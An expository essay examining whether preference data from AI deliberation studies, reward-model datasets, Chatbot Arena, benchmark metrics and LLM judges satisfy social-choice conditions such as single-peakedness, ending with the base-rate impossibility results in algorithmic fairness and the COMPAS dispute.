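The experiments measured how much participants endorsed the statements and how much their views on the question changed. Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that more than 5,700 people took part and that over 56% preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues report that participants approved of the revised statements more than the originals, and that groups were less divided after the process than before.

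None of these results measures single-peakedness. Participants may strongly endorse three statements, and their rankings of them may still produce a Condorcet cycle. Reduced division does not show that people share a dimension either, since agreement on favourites and S usually moved in opposite directions in the deliberative polls. No published study appears to compare single-peakedness before and after AI-mediated deliberation.

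The rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments could not easily provide such a test. Participants ranked one set of statements before writing critiques and another afterwards, so a change in S could come from the new statements rather than new preferences. The data are public, and an analyst could calculate S for each set separately, but in small groups many rankings will fit a line by chance. A proper test would have a large sample rank the same policies before and after the process, as the deliberative polls did, and would include a comparison group with a human mediator.

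## Human judgements of AI responses

Participants in the deliberative polls ranked every option. Datasets of human judgements about AI responses are far larger, but most contain one judgement per person on one pair of responses. An analyst can see how often one response beat another, but not how any rater would order three of them, and so can't check most datasets for single-peakedness or value restriction.

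### What pairwise judgements leave out

The usual format records very little information. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs, many of them labelled by language models, and fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to 26 million of them. Each pair consists of a conversation and the winning and losing responses, with nothing to link a rater's choices across pairs.

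*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human judgements on answers to about 300,000 questions, or roughly four pairs per question. Most of the source material comes from discussion sites such as Reddit, where the compilers inferred preferences from votes. If a later comment had a higher score than an earlier one, they treated the later comment as preferred. Preferences inferred this way always favour the higher-scoring comment, so they could not form a cycle among the answers to one question, whatever the readers thought.

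Adding more raters per pair does not make it possible to test for majority cycles, which require at least three options. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has three to five independent annotators for each item, drawn from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, but they compare only two responses to each prompt. An analyst can use their judgements to measure how much they disagree, but not to test whether majority preferences cycle.

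When a dataset covers all three pairs among three options, the pooled shares can show that value restriction fails, but not that it holds. Suppose that 60% of a population prefers A to B, 60% prefers B to C, and 55% prefers A to C. The majority preferences don't form a cycle. However, more people prefer A to B than prefer A to C, so some must have the ranking CAB. More people prefer B to C than prefer A to C, so some must have BCA. The two 60% majorities overlap, so some must have ABC. These three rankings form Condorcet's pattern, so the population is not value-restricted, and therefore not single-peaked.

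The same argument works whenever majorities prefer A to B and B to C, but the share that prefers A to C is smaller than both majorities. Moderate stochastic transitivity means that this never happens. It lies between strong and weak stochastic transitivity, and every value-restricted population without tied majorities satisfies it.

Passing the test proves much less, because groups with very different preferences can produce the same pooled shares. The five raters who compared short, medium and long answers had single-peaked preferences and produced three majorities of 60%. Ten raters can produce the same majorities if four rank ABC, two rank CBA and the other four each hold a different remaining ranking. All six rankings then occur, so value restriction fails completely.

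To determine whether AI preference data satisfies the domain restrictions, several raters have to rank the same three or more responses to the same prompt. At least three raters are needed because two rankings can never contain Condorcet's pattern.

### Comparisons of models on Chatbot Arena

The most extensive published tests use data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two models and vote for the better one. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, wanted to find the best model at the lowest cost, and checked which conditions the voting shares satisfied. They used four Arena datasets for their main experiments and three other public datasets as a further check:

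| Data | Condorcet winner | Weak transitivity | Moderate transitivity | Strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena: text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arena: search | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Arena: image generation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Arena: vision | Yes | No | No | No |
| Older Arena text data | Yes | No | No | No |
| TigerLab: video generation | Yes | No | No | No |
| TigerLab: image generation | Yes | Yes | No | No |

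In the vision data, where models answer questions about images, three models form a cycle. Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beats all three. The search data contain no cycle but fail the moderate condition, so if the shares are accurate, the preferences behind them are not value-restricted.

The image-generation data show how weak the evidence for a cycle can be. Among the eight models, which Gharat and colleagues label A to H, B beats D with 52% of the votes, D beats C with 52%, and C beats B with 51%. Distinguishing 52% from an even split at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 2,400 votes on that pair, and distinguishing 51% takes about 9,600. The published matrix gives the vote shares but not the number of votes.

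The rest of the matrix suggests a simpler reading, that the cycle may be due to chance. A beats every other model with at least 60% of the votes. B, C, D and E are nearly tied, with every comparison among them between 48% and 52%, and each beats F, G and H with at least 57%. If visitors liked the middle four equally and different votes decided each pair, chance would produce at least one cycle among them in five cases out of eight. Cycles are less common when random voters each rank all the options, because the same people's rankings decide every pair.

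The existence of a Condorcet winner is better supported. If eight models were evenly matched, there would be only a 1 in 16 chance that one of them beat all the others, and A's narrowest win is by 60% to 40%. The winner in the older text data is GPT-4, which was well ahead of most of its rivals at the time. But reward learning often has to rank several responses from the same model, and a clear winner is harder to find among those than among models of very different quality.

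Gharat and colleagues attribute the violations in image generation and vision to the greater subjectivity of those tasks. Their additional datasets do not support this explanation well, because weak transitivity holds in the TigerLab data on image generation and fails in the older Arena data on text. The choice of models may matter more. The newer text data cover only five models, because the researchers needed public prices for each, while the older data include many weak models. The violation in the older data involves three of these weak models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. The researchers also required only one comparison for each pair of models in the additional datasets, so a single vote could in principle decide a majority.

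### Cycles that come from mixing prompts

Even a certain cycle would be little evidence that people disagree, because the options in these data are models, averaged over many prompts. Suppose a third of the prompts ask for code, a third for fiction and a third for translations. Everyone ranks the models ABC on code, BCA on fiction and CAB on translations. Over all the prompts, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, even though the raters agree on every prompt. Choosing a different model for each kind of task would satisfy everyone.

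*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly treats the apparent cycles in language models' own choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings.

Averaging over prompts can also hide cycles. If most raters prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A on half the prompts, and the reverse on the other half, the pooled shares can be even. A consistent ranking of models therefore does not show that majorities rank the responses to any single prompt consistently.

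The Arena data do bear on the related question of whether a single score for each model can agree with direct comparisons. When a developer compares all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry scores put the options in order of their average win rates. Gharat and colleagues tested whether the winner of each direct comparison also has the higher average, a condition known as the low noise model. This condition fails in all four main datasets. In image generation, C narrowly beats B, but B wins about 54% of its comparisons overall and C about 53%. The difference could again be noise. In this dataset, at least, the score would still identify the best model, since A has both the highest average and a majority against every rival.

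### Many raters for the same responses

PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, comes closer to recording rankings. Its 8,011 conversations come from 1,396 people and involve 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and gave numerical scores to up to four responses. Each person's scores rank the responses they saw, but other participants saw different prompts and responses, so PRISM has almost no profiles in which several people rank the same options.

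In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by contrast, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked many people about the same responses. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, so about 5,000 people saw each prompt. For every prompt, participants chose their favourite of four responses. The researchers hand-picked three of these to lie along a dimension of values, with one at each end and a balanced one between them. The fourth was a standard response from Llama 3.3.

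Most of the prompts used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first contrasts secular and rational values with traditional and religious ones, and the second contrasts self-expression with economic and physical security. The other prompts contrasted individual with collective values, or progressive with traditional gender roles. Averaged over prompts, participants' choices clustered around the balanced position in every country, but substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four combinations of the first two dimensions.

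This design places the responses along a line but records only each person's favourite, so it cannot test whether preferences are single-peaked along that line. Single-peakedness fails if anyone ranks the balanced response below both ends. For example, a person who chose the religious response to a prompt about grief might prefer the secular one to a compromise that tries to be both.

The missing information matters because first choices would be enough if preferences were known to be single-peaked. Suppose that, among the three hand-picked responses, 40% of people favour the traditional one, 25% the balanced one and 35% the secular one. If their preferences are single-peaked, with the balanced response in the middle, it is the median person's first choice and beats both others. But if everyone who favours the traditional or secular response ranks the balanced one last, it loses to each of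 them by 75% to 25%, so the same first choices lead to a different winner.

The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues released with the survey, contains 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten annotators judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses. A response that more than half of the annotators choose as their favourite must be a Condorcet winner, so counting the sets with such a response could give a lower bound on how often a Condorcet winner exists. When no response has a majority of first choices, the first choices alone don't show whether there is a Condorcet winner.

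The survey also shows how the choice of responses can hide disagreement. When models generated four responses independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. If raters never see a religious response, their judgements cannot reveal a conflict over religion, and the dataset might pass a test for consistent majorities only because it omits such responses.

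### Full rankings of the same responses

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the study that produced the most suitable public data. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts for which the ideal response may be a matter of opinion, and ranked four responses to each prompt. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a later version of the data, with 986 prompts and an average of 16.7 participants per prompt. The data are real profiles, with several people ranking the same four responses.

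Hitzig and colleagues combine the rankings by averaging each response's position, which amounts to a Borda count and so cannot reveal a cycle. They study the criteria participants gave for good responses, and whether scores based on those criteria predict rankings. No published study appears to have tested these rankings, or those in PRISM and Community Alignment, for cycles or single-peakedness. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) runs such a check on rankings of language models, but those rankings come from automatic metrics.

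A test would need to compare the results with chance. If 17 people ranked four responses at random, the best line would fit about half of the rankings, so a 50% fit would show no structure. Random rankings would produce a majority cycle in about 8% of sets of three responses. Value restriction is much more demanding, since 17 random rankings of three responses would satisfy it only about 1% of the time. A single unusual participant could also make it fail, so the frequency of cycles would be more informative.

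With panels of only 17 people, sampling error can create or hide a cycle. A follow-up study used larger panels. Its 982 participants each ranked three responses per prompt for up to 20 of 140 prompts, an average of up to 140 rankings per prompt. But two of the three responses were rewrites of the third, so participants may have been nearly indifferent among them.

Raters may care only whether a response is acceptable. If they all do, majority preferences never cycle, however the raters disagree. Such a rater prefers A to B only when they accept A and reject B, so the number who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A equals the number who accept A minus the number who accept B. Majority preference therefore ranks responses by how many raters accept them.

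*Hidden Consensus* (2026) gives some reason to take this case seriously. Three annotators judged responses to each of 107 prompts, and on 79.4% of the prompts at least two of them accepted more than one response. But this does not show that the annotators were indifferent among the responses they accepted, and if they were not, cycles would again be possible.

### A different line for each prompt

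Responses may be ordered by length for one prompt and by political leaning or caution for another. The criteria that participants wrote for Hitzig and colleagues suggest how much the relevant dimension can vary. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants disagreed about whether to take a clear side, so the order might run from opposition through balance to support. For a manager's question about how to avoid hiring women without being sued, it might run from refusal to full compliance within the law.

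Several dimensions can also matter for one prompt. Participants who discussed basic income also asked for statistics, historical examples and an account of where the idea came from. A balanced response could be brief or long, so a single line might not fit everyone's ranking of such responses.

If each prompt has its own line, the lines need not be related, because the median argument uses only the rankings of responses to one prompt. With an odd number of raters, every prompt then has a consistent majority ranking, and a reward model can in principle match all of these rankings. The developer does not have to decide whether a good answer about tax is better than a good answer about grief. Raters only compare responses that answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt does not change the model's predictions.

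### From responses to policies and principles

A developer trains one model to respond to every prompt, so the real choice is among policies. Suppose that a policy has to answer a history question, where responses differ in length, and a medical question, where they differ in caution. Three policies are available:

| Policy | History answer | Medical answer |
|---|---|---|
| P | Short | Very cautious |
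| Q | Medium | Frank |
| R | Long | Moderately cautious |

The first rater cares mainly about the history answer, wants it short, and ranks the responses PQR. The other two care mainly about the medical answer. The second wants it frank and ranks them QRP, while the third wants moderate caution, prefers too much caution to too little, and ranks them RPQ. Majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, even though all three raters' preferences can be single-peaked on each question separately.

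The developer could avoid this comparison by taking the majority's choice on each prompt. That requires a model that can change its answer to one prompt without affecting the others. Even then, every rater may prefer some other policy to the result, as in the earlier example of three raters who each wanted a different feature.

Policies can more plausibly be ordered on a line if they differ in only one setting, such as answer length. But even then, a rater's preferences may not be single-peaked once they are added up over several prompts. Suppose a rater values short, medium and long answers at 4, 1 and 0 on a simple question, and at 0, 1 and 4 on a complex one. Both rankings are single-peaked. A policy that gives answers of the same length to both questions has a total value of 4 if they are short, 2 if they are medium and 4 if they are long, so the rater likes the medium setting least.

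The problem disappears if the values are concave, meaning that each further step towards longer answers adds less value, or takes away more, than the step before. With values of 4, 3 and 0 on the simple question and 0, 3 and 4 on the complex one, the totals are 4, 6 and 4. Sums of concave values are always concave, so the combined preferences stay single-peaked. Rankings alone cannot show whether the values are concave, because both versions of the example give the same ranking on each question.

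Principles raise the same difficulty, since one principle affects the responses to many prompts. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) collected public preferences about general principles and trained a language model to follow the resulting principles. People's views on principles may not match their rankings of particular responses. On the hiring question, participants in Hitzig and colleagues' study on average rated both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone positively. We could not tell from their approval of neutrality in general which of these they would give up when the two conflict.

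OpenAI started with rankings of responses and used them to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the document, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. But participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Even if their rankings all fit a line on every prompt, we still wouldn't know how they would rank the principles themselves.

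## Benchmark criteria and AI judges as voters

AI developers also have rankings that don't come from human raters. When a benchmark scores the same models on accuracy, speed and other metrics, each metric gives a ranking of the models, so an analyst can treat the metrics as voters and the models as alternatives. Because every model has a score on every metric, these profiles lack the gaps found in most human preference data and can be tested directly for single-peakedness and the other conditions.

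### When metrics disagree about models

*Beyond Arrow* tests such profiles, mostly with data from HELM MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and HELM is an evaluation framework that records the accuracy, response time and length of each model's answers. The language models date from 2023 and early 2024. In formal logic, three of them form a cycle:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length |
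|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 bytes |

Lower times and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 Preview beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 Preview on time and length. The three criteria therefore rank the models as the voters do in Condorcet's paradox. Majority voting uses only the order of the scores, so GPT-3.5's advantage of 0.17 bytes in length counts as much as GPT-4 Preview's advantage of 25 percentage points in accuracy.

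A search through many combinations of metrics found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles could still be rare, because 22 models form 1,540 sets of three, and even a low rate of cycles would produce at least one in most subjects.

On questions about human ageing, each metric puts a different model first, but the majorities are consistent:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
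| Accuracy | GPT-4 Preview | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Preview |
| Length | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Preview |

This profile is single-peaked on the line GPT-4 Preview, GPT-4, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 beats each of the others by two metrics to one, and GPT-3.5 comes second. The ranking is consistent but not necessarily useful, because the most accurate model comes last when time and length together outvote accuracy.

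Many leaderboards avoid cycles by ranking models on their average win rate, which gives the same order as a Borda count and so violates independence. On world history questions, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although none of their scores had changed. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding a single model reversed the order of at least one pair of models already on the list.

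### How often the conditions hold

The main experiment in *Beyond Arrow* combines 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of three to six metrics. This gives 3,486 configurations and, with 57 subjects in each, 198,702 profiles. Four of the six metrics measure accuracy and the other two, time and length, measure efficiency.

The experiment tests for single-peakedness, group separability and a third condition, distance restriction, under which any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. Their rankings can differ only by a swap of two neighbouring models, because moving a model past more than one other would change a second pair. Every metric that departs from the common ranking must swap the same two models, since a metric that swapped A with B and one that swapped C with D would disagree about both pairs. The majority therefore follows the common ranking except perhaps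 on that pair, so it cannot cycle.

The majority relation is transitive in 93.65% of the profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. The conditions themselves hold less often, especially if they have to hold in every subject:

| Condition holds in all 57 subjects | All configurations (3,486) | Accuracy metrics only (415) | At least one efficiency metric (3,071) |
|---|---|---|---|
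| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Distance-restricted | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

The accuracy metrics all check whether a model gave the correct answer. They differ only in how much extra text or formatting variation they allow, so they rank models almost identically.

Part of the structure also comes from how ties are broken. In these figures, models with equal scores are ranked alphabetically, so two models that tie on several metrics appear in the same order on all of them. This adds agreement that the scores do not contain. When the researchers broke ties at random instead, the share of configurations that were single-peaked in every subject fell from 40.9% to 30.3%. The share of profiles with transitive majorities barely changed.

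### Where the structure comes from

The results for sets of three metrics show how much depends on the choice of metrics:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, majorities are almost always transitive, even when the profile is not single-peaked. The two accuracy metrics usually agree, and when they do, their two votes out of three decide the result regardless of the efficiency metric. The ranking is therefore consistent because it largely leaves out the trade-off between accuracy and efficiency.

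The trade-off matters more when there is only one accuracy metric. In those cases, random rankings of the same model sets would be single-peaked 46% of the time and have transitive majorities about 82% of the time, and both rates are slightly lower for the real metrics. The real metrics' large overall advantage over random rankings therefore comes mainly from near-duplicate metrics, since 38 of the 42 metric sets contain at least two measures of accuracy.

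The study also tested two collections of datasets for simpler machine-learning methods. The PMLB data covers six classifiers, scored on accuracy and two kinds of robustness, and the OpenML data covers seven, scored on accuracy, training time and prediction time.

| Benchmark | At least one condition holds | Consistent majority ranking | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (accuracy, time and length) | 3,081 of 4,731 | 3,825 of 4,731 | 3,965 of 4,731 |
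| PMLB | 17 of 63 | 51 of 63 | 60 of 63 |
| OpenML | 4 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 61 of 80 |

None of the OpenML datasets is single-peaked. Four meet a condition, and all four are group-separable. Half of the datasets still have a consistent majority ranking. Random rankings would produce one roughly half the time with six classifiers and a third of the time with seven, so PMLB is well above chance and OpenML is only moderately above it. This fits the pattern in HELM MMLU, since accuracy is more closely related to robustness than to speed.

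### A procedure for benchmark designers

*Beyond Arrow* recommends a procedure for choosing or ranking models:

1. Turn each metric's scores on each task into a ranking, and test whether the rankings satisfy one of the three conditions. If they do, use the majority ranking.
2. If no condition holds, check the majority relation itself. If it is complete and transitive, report that ranking.
3. If it is not, look for a model that beats every other.
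4. If there is no such model, find the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group. Report this shortlist and the conflicts within it, then choose according to the purpose of the evaluation, for example by picking the most accurate model.
5. Check whether the result survives small changes in the scores or in the set of questions.

On OpenML, 40 datasets yield a full ranking and another 21 yield only a winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 yield a shortlist that leaves out at least one classifier.

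The final check matters because small score differences decide many comparisons. The researchers repeatedly resampled the exam questions for the 3,825 HELM MMLU profiles that had a consistent ranking on accuracy, time and length. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. Changes of up to 10% in the models' response times could alter the ranking in about a third of the profiles.

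A designer who only wants to know whether existing scores give a consistent ranking could start at the second step. The conditions in the first step are useful if the weights of the metrics might change. Doubling a metric's weight is equivalent to adding a second voter with the same ranking, which cannot violate single-peakedness or group separability. If the total number of votes is odd, the majority ranking therefore stays consistent, although its order may change. Without such a condition, changing the weights could create a cycle.

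### AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges instead of human raters. Jahan and colleagues asked three models to choose between answers to the same question, and checked whether each model's choices among three answers formed a cycle. They did in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

When a judge compares answers A, B and C in pairs and prefers B to both of the others, no choice between A and C can complete a cycle, so Jahan and colleagues treat such cases as untestable. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, choosing C over A completes a cycle, and a judge that chose at random would do so half the time. All three models are therefore much more consistent than chance, though newer models may have different rates.

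Unlike Condorcet's cycles, these occur within a single judge's choices. Single-peakedness and value restriction limit which rankings voters may hold, but a judge whose choices cycle has no ranking.

One possible cause is position bias. If a judge always picks the first answer, and the pairs appear as A and B, then B and C, then C and A, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, agreement with human choices fell by about two percentage points for Gemini-2.5 and Llama-4, but not for GPT-4o, which also had the fewest cycles. Three models are too few to establish a connection between position bias and cycles.

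A bias towards longer answers has the opposite effect on consistency, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, however bad its choices are. GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with the human choice. The three judges had different cycle rates but agreed with people about equally often, in 68% to 69% of cases.

### Cycles from switching criteria

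A judge can also produce a cycle by applying different criteria to different pairs. Suppose answer A is more honest than B, B is more truthful than C, and C is more helpful than A. A judge that compares the first pair only on honesty, the second only on truthfulness and the third only on helpfulness will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each criterion on its own could still rank the three answers consistently.

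Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Each dataset creates cycles by switching between three of these criteria. A Bradley–Terry reward model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the comparisons correctly. No reward model can predict more than two of the three comparisons in a complete cycle, or 67%, so the Bradley–Terry model came close to the limit on three of the four datasets.

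The alternative model that Zhang and colleagues propose predicted 100% on all four. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single reward. In the simplest version, A has the numbers (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and the log odds that a judge prefers A to B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If the second number is 1 for every response, this reduces to a₁ − b₁, the Bradley–Terry model. But if the pairs of numbers for three responses are points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with log odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%.

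The experiment shows that switching criteria can produce cycles that no reward model can fit. It doesn't show how often human raters or AI judges switch criteria, because the researchers built the cycles into the data. On RewardBench, an ordinary benchmark for reward models, the new model's advantage was 7.4 percentage points when both models used a small language model, but only 1.3 points with a larger one. These gains, like those of Huang and colleagues' model, are only weak evidence of cycles in ordinary preferences.

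### Models' own choices

Two studies examine the choices language models make when they aren't asked to judge quality for a developer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to start work on the one they chose. One experiment used 200 questions, most of them from Quora, and the other used 180 professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

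More capable models had fewer cycles among the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the share of sets of three that formed a cycle. Their preferences were also stronger, which alone would reduce the number of cycles. If a model chooses among three tasks according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, its choices form a cycle about 13% of the time. Doubling the rewards to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the tasks in the same order but lowers the rate of cycles to about 3%.

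Position bias explains part of the trend. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's bias was so strong that the odds of its choosing the first of two equally attractive tasks were 257 to 1. Because the researchers randomised the order, a model that always chose the first task would in effect choose at random and produce a cycle a quarter of the time. When they excluded the models with strong position biases, the correlation on Quora weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On GDPval, the correlation was −0.25 and not significant. Wang and colleagues still prefer the results for all 20 models, arguing that cyclic choices are incoherent whatever their cause.

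*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* studies repeated choices instead. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. The researchers varied the wording and order of the options and recorded how often each model chose each item.

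If a model had one score for each item, added independent random noise to each score, and chose the item with the higher total, its choices would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The study found larger violations than chance would produce in nearly every combination of model and task, and they remained when the wording and order were fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

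The study explains this with a mixture of orderings: for each choice, a model uses ordering k with probability πₖ, and under that ordering it chooses i over j with probability

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ),

where θᵢₖ is the score of item i in ordering k and αₖ is the chance that the model picks at random. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, appears to have several opinions about the population of Denver. Its main ordering places Denver 41st among the 50 cities, while two others place it third.

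To test the explanation, the researchers hid all the choices for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and the runaway car and small or absent for jokes and cities. In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to essentially one ordering. A mixture of orderings therefore cannot explain every violation. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a mixture from random errors that are correlated across comparisons.

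These findings are compatible with fewer cycles in more capable models, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a model follows the ordering ABC 80% of the time, BCA 10% and CAB 10%. It prefers A to B in 90% of choices, B to C in 90%, and A to C in 80%. Its majority choices are consistent, but its choice probabilities violate strong stochastic transitivity, because 80% is less than 90%. If it draws an ordering independently for each choice, one round of three choices forms a cycle 17% of the time. Cycles become rarer as the model follows ABC more often, but an analyst could still detect the other two orderings with enough repeated choices.

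The two studies would conflict if greater capability meant having only one ordering, but the evidence on this is mixed. Gemma 4 31B, which is newer and larger than Gemma 3 12B, has one ordering for the runaway car, while Gemma 3 12B has about two. For jokes, Gemma 4 31B has about three orderings and Gemma 3 12B has one. No model appears in both studies, and the study with repeated choices includes none of the most capable models, so it cannot show whether those models' preferences reduce to a single ordering.

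## Equal base rates in algorithmic fairness

The restrictions so far limit which rankings voters, raters or metrics may produce. In algorithmic fairness, the input is a population divided into groups, and the rule gives each person a score or a decision. Restricting the input to populations whose groups have equal base rates removes the contradiction. Equal base rates mean that the same share of each group has the outcome the rule is meant to predict.

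The contradiction came to light in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected, because a tool that is equally reliable for two groups with different reoffending rates must have unequal error rates.

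### Calibration and balance

Suppose that a share b of a group has the outcome. Let y be the average score of the people with the outcome and x the average score of the people without it. The average score of the whole group is then b·y + (1 − b)·x. If the scores are calibrated, a share s of the people with a score of s has the outcome. Adding up over all the scores, the group's average score must equal its base rate:

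b·y + (1 − b)·x = b.

Kleinberg and colleagues combine calibration with balance, which requires x to be the same in both groups and y to be the same in both groups. The equation can be rearranged as

x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b).

Under balance, the left side is the same for both groups. The right side is the odds of the outcome, which differ whenever the base rates do. If the base rates differ, the original equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1. The fraction on the left is then undefined, but the original equation holds for every b. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with the outcome must then score 1 and everyone else 0. The two exceptions to the theorem are therefore equal base rates and perfect prediction.

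The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges. Kleinberg and colleagues even assume that the scorer knows the exact risk for every combination of recorded features. Recording the same features for more people would therefore not resolve the conflict, unless those features completely determined the outcome.

Calibration is also stronger than the argument needs. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, require only that the average score differ from the base rate by the same amount in both groups. For example, if two-thirds of one group and one-third of another have the outcome, average scores of 5/6 and 1/2 are both too high by 1/6. These scores meet the weaker condition but are not calibrated. In terms of x and y, the difference between the average score and the base rate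 is

x − b(x + 1 − y).

If two groups share x and y but have different base rates, this difference can be the same for both only if x + 1 − y = 0, which again means that x = 0 and y = 1. Stewart and colleagues reach the same result when the condition compares ratios instead of differences. A designer therefore cannot escape the impossibility by accepting inaccurate scores and requiring only that they be equally inaccurate for each group.

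### Precision and error rates

Many tools produce a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to label a defendant high-risk. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom it fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Northpointe claimed that COMPAS had the same precision for both groups, a property Chouldechova calls predictive parity.

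Let p be a group's base rate. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − miss rate) of the group and wrongly flags a share (1 − p) × (false positive rate). By the definition of precision, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − precision) / precision. Therefore

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

This is Chouldechova's formula. With a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4, it gives these results for every 1,000 people:

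| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A designer could instead equalise precision and the false positive rate, but the miss rates would then differ. With a precision of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, the tool would miss 70% of the people with the outcome in the first group and 30% in the second.

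In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending were 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. If COMPAS had had equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups, the false positive rate would also have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

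The formula allows one exception that calibration does not. If a tool never flags anyone wrongly, its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so the miss rates can also be equal, whatever the base rates. Calibration excludes this case because it also requires that, among the people the tool does not flag, the same share have the outcome in both groups. With equal miss rates and different base rates, these shares differ.

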